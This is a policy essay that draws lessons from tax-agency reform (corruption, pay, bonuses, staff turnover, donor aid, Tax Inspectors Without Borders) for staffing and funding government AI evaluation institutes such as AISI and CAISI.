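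In 2000 President Museveni called the authority a "den of thieves". Its employees later asked for higher pay as a way to curb corruption. Olupot reports in *Ssendaula Rejects URA Salary Raise* that the finance minister refused, telling a commission of inquiry that employees were already highly paid and that moral decay caused the corruption.

The employees had a point, because their salaries had not changed in cash terms between 1991 and 1998. By 2000 they earned only four to five times as much as comparable civil servants. But Fjeldstad argues that this decline cannot explain the corruption by itself. The authority still had no trouble attracting people to jobs in tax collection, and its own staff competed hard for posts in the operational departments. Some of them may have wanted these jobs for the chance to take bribes.

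The reputation of Uganda's tax authority has not recovered. Afrobarometer's *Misuse, corruption, unfairness erode support for broadening Uganda's tax base* (2023) reports that 56% of Ugandans said most or all tax officials were corrupt, and 35% said they trusted the authority somewhat or a lot. These are opinions, and some people who have never paid a bribe may be repeating what they have heard.

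### What a corrupt officer stands to lose

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler gave the standard argument for paying officials well, which is that a well-paid official loses more if he is caught and dismissed. In a simple version, an officer who cares only about money takes any bribe larger than

p × (W − A) × m,

where p is the chance that the bribe costs him his job, W is his monthly pay, A is what he could earn each month elsewhere, and m is the number of months he would otherwise have stayed.

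Suppose a customs officer earns 1,000 a month, could earn 300 elsewhere, expects to stay for 60 months and has a 2% chance of dismissal if he takes a bribe. He will take any bribe above 840. Doubling his pay raises that threshold to 2,040, while raising the chance of dismissal to 10% at his original pay raises it to 4,200. An importer who offers 3,000 to hide a container would succeed after the pay rise but fail after the improvement in detection. Better detection may also cost less than the pay rise.

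Tanzania raised pay at its revenue authority without making the detection of corruption reliable. Some staff of the authority's investigation unit took bribes to overlook corruption, and in December 2000 the authority retired 24 of them, including the unit's head.

The authority had also created a problem in 1996, when it turned away the old staff it considered corrupt. Many of the customs officers among them joined clearing agencies, the firms that take importers' goods through customs, and others set up their own. They knew the loopholes and still had friends inside the authority. In the example, if a dismissed officer can earn 1,500 a month at a clearing agency, the threshold after the pay rise falls from 2,040 to 600, below its level before the rise.

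Family obligations can also absorb part of a pay rise. Many officers have relatives who see them as patrons with a duty to share, and *Tax evasion and fiscal corruption*, a study of the Tanzanian and Ugandan authorities, suggests that relatives may expect more from an officer who earns more. High pay can even create a market in jobs. In Azerbaijan in the late 1990s, a regular customs official reportedly had to pay $100,000 for a lucrative post and expected to earn it back in six months. Most of that price was for expected bribes, but a high salary would also make buyers willing to pay more.

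Fjeldstad found few studies clearly showing that higher pay goes with less corruption. But very low pay can lead to corruption. Cambodian civil servants earned about $0.60 a day in 2000, which few families could live on, so they had to find money elsewhere. A living wage is probably necessary for honesty, but paying far more achieves little if corrupt officers are rarely caught.

### How a pay advantage disappears

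Inflation can undo a pay reform without anyone deciding to cut salaries. If a government freezes pay for eight years while prices rise by 10% a year, a salary keeps only about 47% of its purchasing power (1/1.1⁸). Because no single year's loss looks like a crisis, a finance ministry can easily put off a raise.

An agency that wants to keep its staff has to track rival employers' pay as well as inflation. If it starts out paying 50% more than private firms, then freezes its salaries while theirs rise by 10% a year, it loses its advantage in a little over four years. Uganda's multiple of eight or nine compared the authority's pay with the civil service's, so it is weak evidence of how that pay compared with what a good accountant could have earned in a private firm. The multiple was also an average. In 2002 the authority's top grade earned 34 times as much as its bottom grade, so some junior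 staff may have gained much less than average from the reform.

Reviewing pay against market salaries each year would prevent much of this, if the agency had secure funding. A salary supplement paid by a foreign donor, for example, may stop when the project ends.

In a fast-growing industry, the pay gap widens even if the government gives regular rises. Suppose an AI evaluation institute starts at 80% of market pay and raises salaries by 3% a year, while developers raise theirs by 20% a year. After four years, the institute pays 43% of the market rate.

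### Bonuses for tax collectors in Punjab

A bonus is meant mainly to make people work harder. The best evidence on bonuses comes from property tax in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2015) reports a randomised experiment run with the provincial government. The experiment randomly assigned 218 of the province's 482 tax districts, called circles, to one of three bonus schemes for two years. Each circle's team consisted of an inspector who set the tax bills, a clerk and a constable. On average, a team in the schemes received 30% of whatever it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue, and many officials at least doubled their salaries.

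| Scheme | What the bonus depended on | Current-year revenue in the second year, compared with circles without bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Money collected above the benchmark | 16% higher |
| Revenue Plus | The same, with up to three quarters of base salary added or taken away for taxpayer satisfaction and accurate assessments | 8% higher |
| Flexible Bonus | A wider list of criteria, plus the department's own judgement | 4% higher, which could be chance |

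The simplest scheme raised the most money and earned the government a return of 35 to 51%, with no noticeable fall in taxpayers' satisfaction. Revenue Plus made taxpayers slightly happier but returned only 14 to 28%. The Flexible Bonus did no better than the other schemes on any measured outcome, and taxpayers in Flexible Bonus circles rated the tax department's quality lower than those in circles without bonuses did.

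However, the bonuses also made bribes more expensive. The tax on a rented home in Punjab is ten times that on an owner-occupied one, so an inspector can save a landlord a lot of money by recording the wrong category. Suppose the tax on a rented house is 10,000 rupees, but the inspector records it as owner-occupied and the landlord pays 1,000. If the two split the 9,000 saving equally, the bribe is 4,500. With a 30% bonus on any extra tax, the inspector gives up 2,700 by cheating. If he recovers that before they split the rest, the bribe rises to 5,850, and the government still collects only 1,000.

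Sometimes the bonus prevents the bribe. Suppose the inspector also fears getting caught and would need 7,000 to accept that risk. The landlord would still gain by paying him that much. But the bonus raises the amount the inspector needs to 9,700, which is more than the landlord would save, so the inspector records the house correctly.

Khan and colleagues found signs of both effects in a survey of more than 16,000 properties. Most owners in the bonus circles were not reassessed and paid the same tax, but they reported that the going bribe for a property like theirs was about 594 rupees ($6), or 32%, higher. A few owners were reassessed and paid much more tax, but did not report higher bribes. Their properties were worth more than most and were more often commercial. There was also some evidence that politically connected owners lost their protection from reassessment.

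How much harder the collectors worked is unclear. Khan and colleagues were told that collectors often already knew a property's true tax liability and used this knowledge to extract bribes. If so, the government was partly paying them to report what they already knew.

The same researchers later tested a non-cash reward. Inspectors care where they work, and politics often decides who gets which post. *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) reports a two-year experiment, involving 525 inspectors, on letting the best performers choose their next location first. The scheme increased the annual growth rate of revenue by 30 to 41%, so growth of 10% a year would become 13 or 14%. An inspector who wanted a place nobody else wanted had little reason to try harder, because he would get it anyway. The inspectors with the most to gain, according to the researchers' model, improved more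 than the others.

### From tax office to taxpayer

Specialists who leave a tax office often go to work for the people it examines or their advisers. In 2021 the New York Times identified at least 35 people who had gone from a large accounting firm to a US government tax post and back to the same firm. At least 16 of them became partners when they returned. Many had worked on tax rules rather than audits, but their careers show how much firms value inside knowledge. Samuel Maruca, who had built the IRS unit that challenged Microsoft, also went back to private practice.

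The prospect of such a job could make an examiner lenient towards a future employer, or it could make him tougher, to show how good he is. Research on other US agencies has found both effects. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that, overall, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, had enforced the rules more aggressively if they later joined firms that defended clients against the commission.

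The difference probably depends on what the new employer wants. A law firm wants someone who can win a hard case, while a patent applicant benefits directly from a lenient examiner. An AI developer could want either skill or leniency. Its safety team needs people who can find serious flaws, but its managers may hold a delayed release against the examiner who caused it. The developer under examination is also one of the best employers in the field, so an examiner cannot easily avoid the conflict by moving to a different firm.

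People already move in both directions between AI companies and government institutes. AISI recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving government. Her example doesn't show how many examiners make the same move. An institute could help outsiders judge this by publishing each year how many technical staff left and where they went.

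A compulsory waiting period before an examiner can join a developer reduces the conflict of interest, but it makes the public job less attractive. Someone who works in government for two years and then has to stay out of the industry for another year gives up three years of industry pay.

### The IRS loses a third of its auditors

Recent departures from the IRS show how quickly a tax agency can lose expertise. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, counted 31,273 employees, about 30% of the workforce, who left or accepted an offer to leave between January 2025 and January 2026. The IRS hired about 2,000 people in the same period, so the net fall was 28%. *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) reports a similar fall in 2025, from about 102,000 employees to about 74,000.

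About 33% of IRS revenue agents, who audit taxpayers' financial records, left. An agency that lost 10% of its auditors a year and replaced none would take almost four years to lose that share. The agents left because the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce and gave employees incentives to go, not because IRS pay had suddenly become worse. A government can therefore lose specialists quickly even if its pay scale stays the same.

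The IRS still did better than expected at sending out refunds in the 2026 tax season, according to Erin Collins, the national taxpayer advocate, who leads an independent watchdog within the agency. But taxpayers who needed help from a person often struggled to get it. Routine work that computers can do held up better than work that needed staff. The effect on complex audits will take longer to appear, because these audits last for years and companies can then appeal.

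New recruits won't fill the gap immediately either. If a revenue agent needs five years of experience to audit a multinational alone, someone hired in 2026 will be ready in 2031. Until then, experienced agents have to spend part of their week training the recruits. The problem is worse in the small transfer pricing units that many poorer countries have. A unit of six that loses two people may lose the only one who has ever negotiated a settlement with a mining company.

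### How AISI hires

AISI has hired faster than normal civil service recruitment allows. British departments must usually fill jobs through open competition, under rules that an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces. In 2024 AISI told the commission that its candidates expected to go from application to starting work in about a week. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes how the commission let AISI hire a small number of people outside open competition without seeking permission for each one, as long as the jobs and the hiring process met agreed conditions. Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report on its appointments. The commission later raised the limit and offered the arrangement, called a "class approval", to other organisations.

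These checks matter because open competition exists to stop ministers and managers from hiring their friends. Peru and Uganda also gave their tax agencies freedom over hiring, and in Uganda networks of relatives and allies still spread through the authority. AISI is free to hire quickly, but an outside body can see how it uses that freedom and can withdraw it.

The appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* covers people at or above the grade or salary of a director, the second-lowest grade of the senior civil service. AISI has 15 entries dated between April and October 2025, each approved for 24 months. They include software engineers, research scientists, the head of testing, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and the chief information security officer. If these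 people started when the department reported them, their terms will end between spring and autumn 2027.

Some of them may be able to stay. Under the rules in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, a department can ask to extend an appointment at this level, and there is a separate route for making suitable people permanent. But staff cannot count on either, and a developer can offer them a permanent job at any time. The list also covers only better-paid staff hired this way, so it doesn't show what share of AISI's technical staff are on fixed terms.

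### The pay gap

An engineer on that list can count as director level without managing anyone, because the category includes people who are paid a director's salary. *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement from June 2026, gives a salary range of £100,000 to £162,500. AISI's 2025 advertisements for technical staff offered about £65,000 to £145,000, partly as a special allowance on top of a civil service salary.

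Most federal technical staff in the United States are on a pay scale whose maximum was $195,200 in 2025. Salvador and colleagues put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000.

| Job | Annual pay | In dollars, at $1.30 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| AISI technical staff, 2025 advertisements | £65,000–£145,000 | $85,000–$189,000 |
| AISI director, 2026 advertisement | £100,000–£162,500 | $130,000–$211,000 |
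| US federal technical staff, normal maximum in 2025 | $195,200 | $195,200 |
| The same, with all bonuses and awards | $250,600 | $250,600 |
| Software engineer at an AI company, median | More than $500,000 | More than $500,000 |

AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, even though its highest technical salary is slightly below the normal American maximum. So low pay alone cannot explain why CAISI is so small. Salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, which makes AISI's offer more competitive than it looks in the table. AISI also has a much bigger budget, hires quickly, and gives its researchers access to unreleased models and a route to the prime minister. Many staff at South Africa's tax agency stayed for years because they believed in its purpose, and some AI researchers probably feel the same about safety.

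An American who leaves a developer for CAISI may have to give up shares as well as salary. Federal conflict of interest rules often require new officials to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and these can be worth far more than several years' pay. The White House also removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director within days, apparently in part because he had worked at Anthropic. If experience at a leading developer counts against candidates, higher pay won't bring in many of the people who know frontier models best.

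The government can pay above the normal maximum. IFP says CAISI would need to do so for senior researchers and team leaders, through special grades for scientists or posts outside the usual scale. The House committee's bill would allow up to 15 such experts. If each earned $500,000, their salaries would total $7.5 million, three quarters of CAISI's current budget, so more freedom over pay would help little without more money.

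### Can people do the job in two years?

The American government prefers to recruit specialists for a "tour of duty", a short spell in public service by someone who expects to return to industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed money to recruit people this way, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The US Tech Force, a wider federal programme that began in December 2025, takes groups of 1,000 people for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That suggests many technologists would consider a short stay, though expressing interest takes little effort and few of them are likely to be experts in testing frontier models.

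Short stays work better for AI testing than for tax audits. The IRS began auditing Microsoft in 2007, and the team that rebuilt the case presented its findings in 2014, so a specialist on a two-year term would have seen only part of the audit. An AI evaluation lasts weeks or months, so a tester can complete many in two years. Testers who come from a developer also know how the latest models work, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Those who return to industry may take good testing habits with them.

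The harm from short terms depends on how long newcomers take to learn the job. Someone who needs six months has three quarters of a two-year term left to do the job well, and someone who needs a year has half. A transfer pricing specialist who needs three years of training would leave before finishing it.

An institute with 100 testers on two-year terms also has to hire 50 people a year, or about one a week. If it takes three months to replace each person, 11 of the 100 posts are empty at any time. Senior testers have to interview all the candidates, which takes them away from their own work. A hiring freeze would do serious damage within months.

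High turnover also makes it harder to keep track of what developers have said and done. A tester who remembers that a company promised to fix a flaw last year can check whether it did. Written records help, but only if someone knows they exist. An examiner whose term ends in six months is also probably already thinking about the next employer.

These problems get worse if people don't leave industry at all. Salvador and colleagues propose a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. They suggest trying this in the Department of War, where it might be reasonable for work such as building internal software. But it would be a poor way to staff CAISI's testing of frontier models, because a developer's employee would either be examining his own employer or seeing a competitor's secrets.

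Short terms are therefore a reasonable way to hire many of the people who attack and measure models, provided that others stay long enough to remember earlier work and judge the newcomers. AISI seems to recognise this for its director, who must agree to an expected but non-binding stay of at least three years. Continuity matters just as much for the head of testing and the security chief, but both posts are approved for only 24 months. AISI could use the route to permanent posts for these two roles first, and leave more of the research jobs on fixed terms.

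### Why bonuses would not work for AI examiners

Punjab could pay by results because the results were easy to count. Taxpayers paid through bank branches, so the researchers could check the revenue figures against bank records, and a formula gave the correct tax for each property. An AI evaluation institute has no comparable measure of its results.

If AISI paid its testers for each vulnerability they found, testers could report one flaw as five, or concentrate on weak models where flaws are easy to find. A tester who spent six weeks attacking a strong model and failed would earn nothing, even though ministers would want to know that a skilled attacker had failed. Paying for each completed evaluation would reward testers for rushing, and a rushed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

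The Punjab results suggest that adding more criteria is unlikely to solve this. The more criteria a scheme had, the less extra revenue it raised, and the scheme that relied partly on managers' judgement produced no measurable improvement. Performance pay for AI testers would have to rely mostly on managers' judgement.

A bonus could also strengthen a tester's bargaining position, as it did for the tax inspectors. A developer that wanted a tester to overlook a flaw would have to make up for the lost bonus, perhaps with a better job offer later. There is no evidence that any tester at AISI or CAISI has made such a deal, but one would be hard to detect, because a tester who didn't try to find a flaw would report the same result as one who tried and failed.

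Rewards for results make more sense for outsiders with one narrow task. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got its model to answer a fixed set of questions about biology. A judge can check a claim by running the jailbreak, and OpenAI pays nothing if nobody succeeds. Governments could offer similar prizes, but they would still need salaried staff to choose the questions and to look for dangers that nobody had anticipated.

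The postings experiment may be a better model for permanent staff, because it rewarded employees with something they valued and the government already controlled. AISI could give its best testers first choice of which model or research problem to work on. Managers would still have to rank testers without a revenue figure, but a mistaken ranking would do less harm than a mistaken bonus because nobody's income would depend on it.

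## What did foreign money and templates achieve?

Foreign donors paid for part of the salaries, computers and training in many of the new tax agencies. From the 1980s on, they also gave dozens of governments much the same advice: introduce a value added tax (VAT), open a large taxpayer office, and turn the tax agency into a semi-autonomous revenue authority (SARA).

### How donors shaped tax reform

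Donors had the most influence when they attached conditions to loans. The IMF pays out its loans in instalments. Before releasing the next one, its board reviews whether the government has kept its promises, such as sending a VAT law to parliament or opening a large taxpayer office by the end of June. The World Bank also lends to government budgets, usually paying after the government has taken agreed steps, known as prior actions. These conditions give a finance minister who is short of money a strong reason to pass a law he might otherwise put off for years.

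Other aid went into the tax office itself. Resident advisers, often former tax officials from richer countries, worked there for a year or more. Donors bought computers, paid for training and sometimes topped up salaries. Nine donors, including Norway, Kuwait and the European Union, pooled $27.47 million in a fund for tax assistance that the IMF launched in 2011. The World Bank approved $1.5 billion for 40 tax-related investment projects in 28 countries in fiscal years 2016 to 2019, mostly to improve tax administration, according to its Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Support for Domestic Revenue Mobilization*.

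Each kind of foreign help has a weakness. A computer system or a salary top-up outlasts the project only if the agency can pay for it afterwards. Advisers under pressure to show results may do the difficult work themselves, so the staff learn little. Once a lender has made the last payment, it can no longer enforce the loan's conditions by withholding money.

The parts of the standard package were meant to support one another. A VAT requires firms to keep invoices and work out their own tax, a large taxpayer office monitors the firms that pay most of it, and a SARA can hire the accountants needed. Dom found some evidence that African countries with a SARA came to rely less on trade taxes and more on taxes on goods and services, as international advisers recommended. The new agencies may therefore have helped governments carry out the rest of the package.

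### Agencies that only looked right

In 2013 the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews argued that many reforms of this kind amount to isomorphic mimicry. The reformers copy the form of a successful institution without acquiring its ability to do the work, much as some harmless snakes have the colours of venomous ones. Donors can encourage mimicry without intending to, because form is much easier to check than ability. A lender can read a new statute in an afternoon, but would need months inside the agency to find out whether the auditors can win an argument with a mining company.

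SARAs are a reasonable test of this idea. If governments adopted them mainly to please donors, adoption should depend on who the donors were, the agencies should look alike, and revenue should not rise much. Adoption did depend on the donor: British aid favoured SARAs and French aid did not. Dom describes remarkably similar structures across Africa and traces them to regional benchmarking and a small circle of international tax professionals. Dom also found no robust increase in revenue on average.

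British aid may also have paid for reforms that governments already wanted, and agencies with similar problems may sensibly choose similar structures. The average also hides cases such as Zambia, where the revenue authority took away some of the ruling party's means of rewarding its supporters, but politicians left it alone because they needed the money. Mimicry probably explains some SARAs, but Dom's averages cannot show how many.

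Copied rules can also fail in a capable agency. Chile, whose tax administration is among the stronger ones in Latin America, adopted the standard international rules against profit shifting in the early 2010s. *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022) used tax and customs records to follow multinationals before and after the change. The rules did not reduce the companies' transfers to lower-tax countries, and the companies did not pay significantly more tax. Tax advisers told the researchers that demand for their services had grown enormously. Chile had put the reform into practice, but the companies bought better advice. A standard AI test has the same weakness if every developer knows it in advance.

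### Why Rwanda did better

Rwanda adopted the same package with more success. The genocide of 1994 killed or drove out many of its tax officials, and revenue that year fell below 4% of GDP. The government created the Rwanda Revenue Authority in 1997 and introduced VAT in 2001. Britain supported the authority for more than a decade with advisers, training and computer systems, which cost a little over £20 million. Tax revenue rose from about 10% of GDP in 1998 to about 13% in 2010 and more than 15% by the late 2010s. By 2010 the authority was collecting more than Britain's whole contribution each month.

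Foreign help cannot be the main reason Rwanda did better than Uganda, because Uganda also had plenty of it and its revenue stalled at about 12% of GDP. Rwanda's leaders badly wanted the tax revenue. In the early 2000s aid paid for about half of the government's budget, which gave donors leverage over President Paul Kagame, and in 2012 several of them suspended aid over Rwanda's role in the fighting in eastern Congo. That dependence gave the government a reason to protect a tax agency that made it less reliant on donors. The length of British support mattered too. A recruit who joined in 1998 could be running a department before the advisers left, which is rarely possible in a three-year project.

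Other countries would find this hard to copy. Kagame's government tolerates little opposition, so few taxpayers could resist the authority. The economy was also growing by 7 or 8% a year, and more firms became large enough to tax. Nobody can say how much revenue Rwanda would have raised without British help.

### What the evaluations found

IMF economists Chami, Darkey and Williams (2021) tried to measure the effect of the Fund's own advice in 115 countries from 2000 to 2018. *A Time to Build* measures that advice by how much time the experts spent working. In low-income countries, 10% more expert time was associated with a 1.2% higher tax-to-GDP ratio in the long run. The increase is proportional, so a country that collects 12% of GDP would collect 12.14%. For all countries together, the increase was about 0.4%.

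The estimate for low-income countries is shaky because it comes from only 19 countries, and the same equation implies that their tax ratios fall as they get richer, the opposite of what most research finds. The estimate may therefore reflect something other than the effect of assistance. Chami and colleagues also cite earlier research in which revenue conditions attached to IMF loans raised tax revenue, so conditions do seem to work, at least while a loan is running.

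A later IMF study, *Enhancing Tax Capacity* (Atsebi, Gueorguiev and Nose, 2025), estimated how much a stronger tax administration raises revenue. It built an index of administrative strength for 121 countries from tax agencies' answers to an international survey, and thirty IMF experts judged how much weight to give each practice. Since a country with more revenue can afford a better tax office, a simple comparison of countries would have exaggerated the benefit. The study therefore used only the differences in strength that could be predicted from past IMF assistance. Moving from the 33rd to the 67th percentile of the index raised tax revenue by 1.2% of GDP on average, and by 1.7% in emerging and developing economies.

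Few countries improve that much. The move requires a rise of 0.14 on the index, but the median change between 2017 and 2022 was close to zero, and even a country at the 75th percentile gained only 0.04. If the effect is proportional, a rise of 0.04 is worth about 0.5% of GDP in a developing economy. The same improvement also produced less than half as large a gain in low-income countries as in emerging markets, and a smaller gain where institutions were weak.

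These results assume that IMF assistance raises revenue only by strengthening the tax office. But assistance often comes with a loan, and the loan's conditions could raise revenue even if the office didn't improve. Atsebi and colleagues reduce this problem by accounting for changes in tax policy. The agencies also described their own practices in the survey, so some that only look reformed may have been recorded as reformed.

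The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rated 76% of the tax-related investment projects that closed in fiscal years 2016 to 2019 as moderately satisfactory or better, compared with 78% of the Bank's other projects. For tax projects, the figure was 86% in the poorer countries that qualify for the Bank's cheapest loans and 67% in other borrowers. But only 22 tax projects closed in the period, and the group had confirmed only about three quarters of the ratings. The 86% and 67% figures match six projects out of seven and six out of nine, so a different rating for one project could greatly change the gap between them.

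Loans to government budgets produced quick results that often did not last. Governments fully or mostly met 70% of the tax targets in these loans. In case studies of seven countries, however, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that governments often reversed the tax policy reforms once the Bank had paid. If a government ends a tax exemption for hotels to get a loan, for example, the hotel owners can keep lobbying after the money arrives and win the exemption back in the next budget. Reforms that made new exemptions harder to grant survived better than reforms that removed particular ones. The group also warned that repeated budget loans could make raising tax seem less urgent to a government.

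The World Bank learned little from this activity. Its staff drew lessons specific to tax from only three of 60 completed operations, and those lessons were general, such as the need for political support. In a separate review of six operations, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that donors rarely coordinated their work closely and that some projects had no baseline for measuring progress.

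### Tax Inspectors Without Borders

Tax Inspectors Without Borders (TIWB) starts with real audits instead of a new law or organisation chart. It sends experienced auditors to work beside local staff on cases that are already open. The OECD's *Final Report on the Feasibility Study into the Tax Inspectors Without Borders* (2013) describes this method as "learning by doing". The idea dates from 2012, and the OECD and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the programme in July 2015.

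A tax administration asks for help with a particular kind of case, often transfer pricing. TIWB finds a serving official from one of 32 partner administrations, or a specialist from a UNDP list of 189 people, some of them retired officials. The expert makes several short visits over one or two years and advises remotely in between. They might suggest which contracts to ask for, or explain why a company's comparison with other firms is misleading. The local auditors must run the case themselves, because TIWB does not allow experts to replace them. The host country pays nothing for the help.

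In Kosovo, TIWB supported a newly created transfer pricing team between August 2018 and May 2020. One expert visited five times and held a sixth session remotely because of the pandemic. With this help, the tax administration began its first transfer pricing audits. Experts in these programmes see confidential company records. TIWB tells its recruits that their duty to keep those records secret never ends, even after they go back to a job in another government's tax office.

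By the end of 2025, TIWB had completed 114 programmes and had another 51 under way, across 71 countries and territories. The figures below come from OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026). Tax assessed is what auditors said companies owed, and tax collected is what the companies paid.

| Region | Programmes | Tax assessed | Tax collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
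| Africa | 96 | $5.45 billion | $2.20 billion | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 22 | $1.00 billion | $318 million | 32% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | $334 million | $79 million | 24% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | $880 million | $122 million | 14% |
| Total | 165 | $7.67 billion | $2.72 billion | 35% |

Companies dispute many assessments, and some cases are still open, so tax authorities may still collect part of the difference. Auditors also disallowed $2.53 billion of losses that companies could have deducted from future profits. At a tax rate of 25%, disallowing them could eventually raise up to another $630 million.

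OECD/UNDP put the return at $125 for every dollar invested in TIWB, which implies a total cost of about $22 million, or $130,000 per programme. That figure includes all the revenue from TIWB's programmes, without subtracting what the local auditors would have collected alone. If an audit brings in $10 million with an expert's help and would have brought in $8 million without it, the expert added only $2 million. If that were typical, the return would fall from $125 to $25, which is still excellent. TIWB would cover its costs even if the experts added only 1% of the revenue.

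Several organisations can also take credit for the same revenue. TIWB runs its African programmes jointly with the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), and its totals include their shared results. ATAF (2026) reports that audits it supported in 2025 collected $685.8 million. TIWB's worldwide total rose by only about $320 million that year, from $2.40 billion in the previous report (OECD/UNDP, 2025). ATAF's figure probably also includes audits outside TIWB, but adding the two figures could count some revenue twice.

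### What remains when the experts leave

TIWB's own review was more positive about revenue than about skills, and concluded that TIWB had "partially achieved" its aim of building audit capacity (TIWB 2020). TIWB had no clear plan for ending its help, followed up too little afterwards, and had stretched its staff by trying to launch 100 programmes by 2020. The review recommended testing whether host governments were committed enough to justify more help, perhaps by making them pay part of the cost after several programmes.

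There are now better examples of lasting results. In Georgia, auditors completed 25 cases with help from TIWB experts, and the tax administration produced its own manual and two training courses. Mongolia set up a transfer pricing division and issued its first transfer pricing assessments. Egypt first received help in 2017 and became a partner administration in June 2025, so its auditors can now advise other countries. Richard Llaque, who was on the Peruvian team that TIWB helped in its early years, has worked as a TIWB expert since 2024.

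Some host countries start another audit programme soon after finishing one. Georgia did so in the same year that it finished its first, and the Seychelles and Paraguay each finished one in 2025 and plan another for 2026. A host may need a new programme to cover a harder subject or because trained staff have left. A record of which auditors from the first programme still work on such cases would help distinguish these reasons.

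Aid cuts will show how much tax agencies can do without help. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain is reducing aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The cuts had not visibly reduced TIWB's work by the end of 2025, when it had more programmes under way than ever. OECD (2026) reports 14 new TIWB programmes that year and more than 22,000 officials trained across all OECD tax programmes. But many of the TIWB programmes running in December 2025 had begun before the largest cuts, so any decline would appear later. TIWB is cheap enough to survive on a few donors. Computer systems and salary top-ups cost far more, so agencies that rely on aid to fund them are more exposed to cuts.

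### Does every country need its own AISI?

AI testing already has its own template, the institutes that Britain and the United States created in 2023. Within about a year, Japan, Singapore, Canada and others had announced similar bodies. In November 2024, ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States have since changed their institutes' names and purposes, and in December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation. A government that copied the 2023 version has to decide which of these purposes it shares.

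An institute can easily acquire a director, a website and a seat in the network without examining a model before release. Visiting experts could not fix this as readily as TIWB's experts do in tax. Zambia's tax authority has legal power over the records of a mining company in Zambia, so an expert can supply the skill it lacks. An AI institute in a country without frontier developers may lack access as well as skill, and AISI cannot pass on access it has by agreement with developers.

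AISI's own access is also insecure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Any country that relies on AISI for early testing therefore also relies on the US government.

Countries have less need for separate AI tests than for separate tax audits. A mining company has different contracts and accounts in each country, but a frontier model is largely the same in Nairobi as in London. One good test of whether the model helps an amateur make a virus can inform every government. Suppose ten governments each have $3 million a year to spend. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, each government could hire eight people and would have almost nothing left for computing. Together, their $30 million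 would pay for slightly more than the think tank's "limited" version of CAISI.

Language and local use are exceptions. In a joint exercise that Singapore led in 2025, network members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They did not need a developer's permission to run the tests, and they found that the models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya could contribute knowledge that AISI did not have.

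Most countries without frontier developers would therefore gain more from taking part in joint testing than from building a full copy of AISI. They would still need a few capable people of their own to question the results, so that ministers don't have to take foreign findings on trust, and to test how models behave in local languages and public services.

Britain may be about to make such sharing easier. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He did not announce a budget or say which countries could take part. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's testing software, but their staff need more than software to know which tests to run or how to interpret a failure.

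TIWB offers a better model for that. It sends tax experts to the country with the case, but here the learners would travel, because AISI's computers and its access to unreleased models are in Britain. Foreign testers could spend several months there working on a real evaluation, if the developer agreed and the testers accepted a lasting duty of secrecy. AISI would have to keep the number of visitors small, because its technical staff would be teaching them while new models kept arriving. It should also avoid setting a target for the number of countries, given TIWB's early rush to 100 programmes.

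Britain has its own reasons for making the offer. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, with new standards that AISI is helping to write. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue that wider use of Inspect would give British testing firms an advantage. Neither motive makes the help less useful, but a country that adopts AISI's standards before it has anyone who can apply them would repeat the mistake of governments that passed model tax laws but had no auditors.

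### When the donor is also under examination

Rich countries' institutes also receive outside help, some of it from the companies they test. In the United States, a bill called the EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST and its centres, including CAISI. IFP supports the bill as a way to pay for fellowships and joint projects with industry, with Congress still funding CAISI's core work. IFP does not discuss what should happen when CAISI tests a donor's model.

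CAISI could easily come to depend on gifts from developers. A $5 million gift from a large developer, on top of the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress, would make up a third of its funds. The developer could easily afford this, but CAISI would have to lay off staff if the company did not renew the gift.

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health stopped a $100 million trial on the benefits of moderate drinking. Five alcohol companies had pledged about $68 million of the cost through the agency's foundation. An internal inquiry found that officials had secretly sought the industry's money and that the trial's design favoured a positive result. The foundation formally separated the companies from the scientists, but they still talked to each other.

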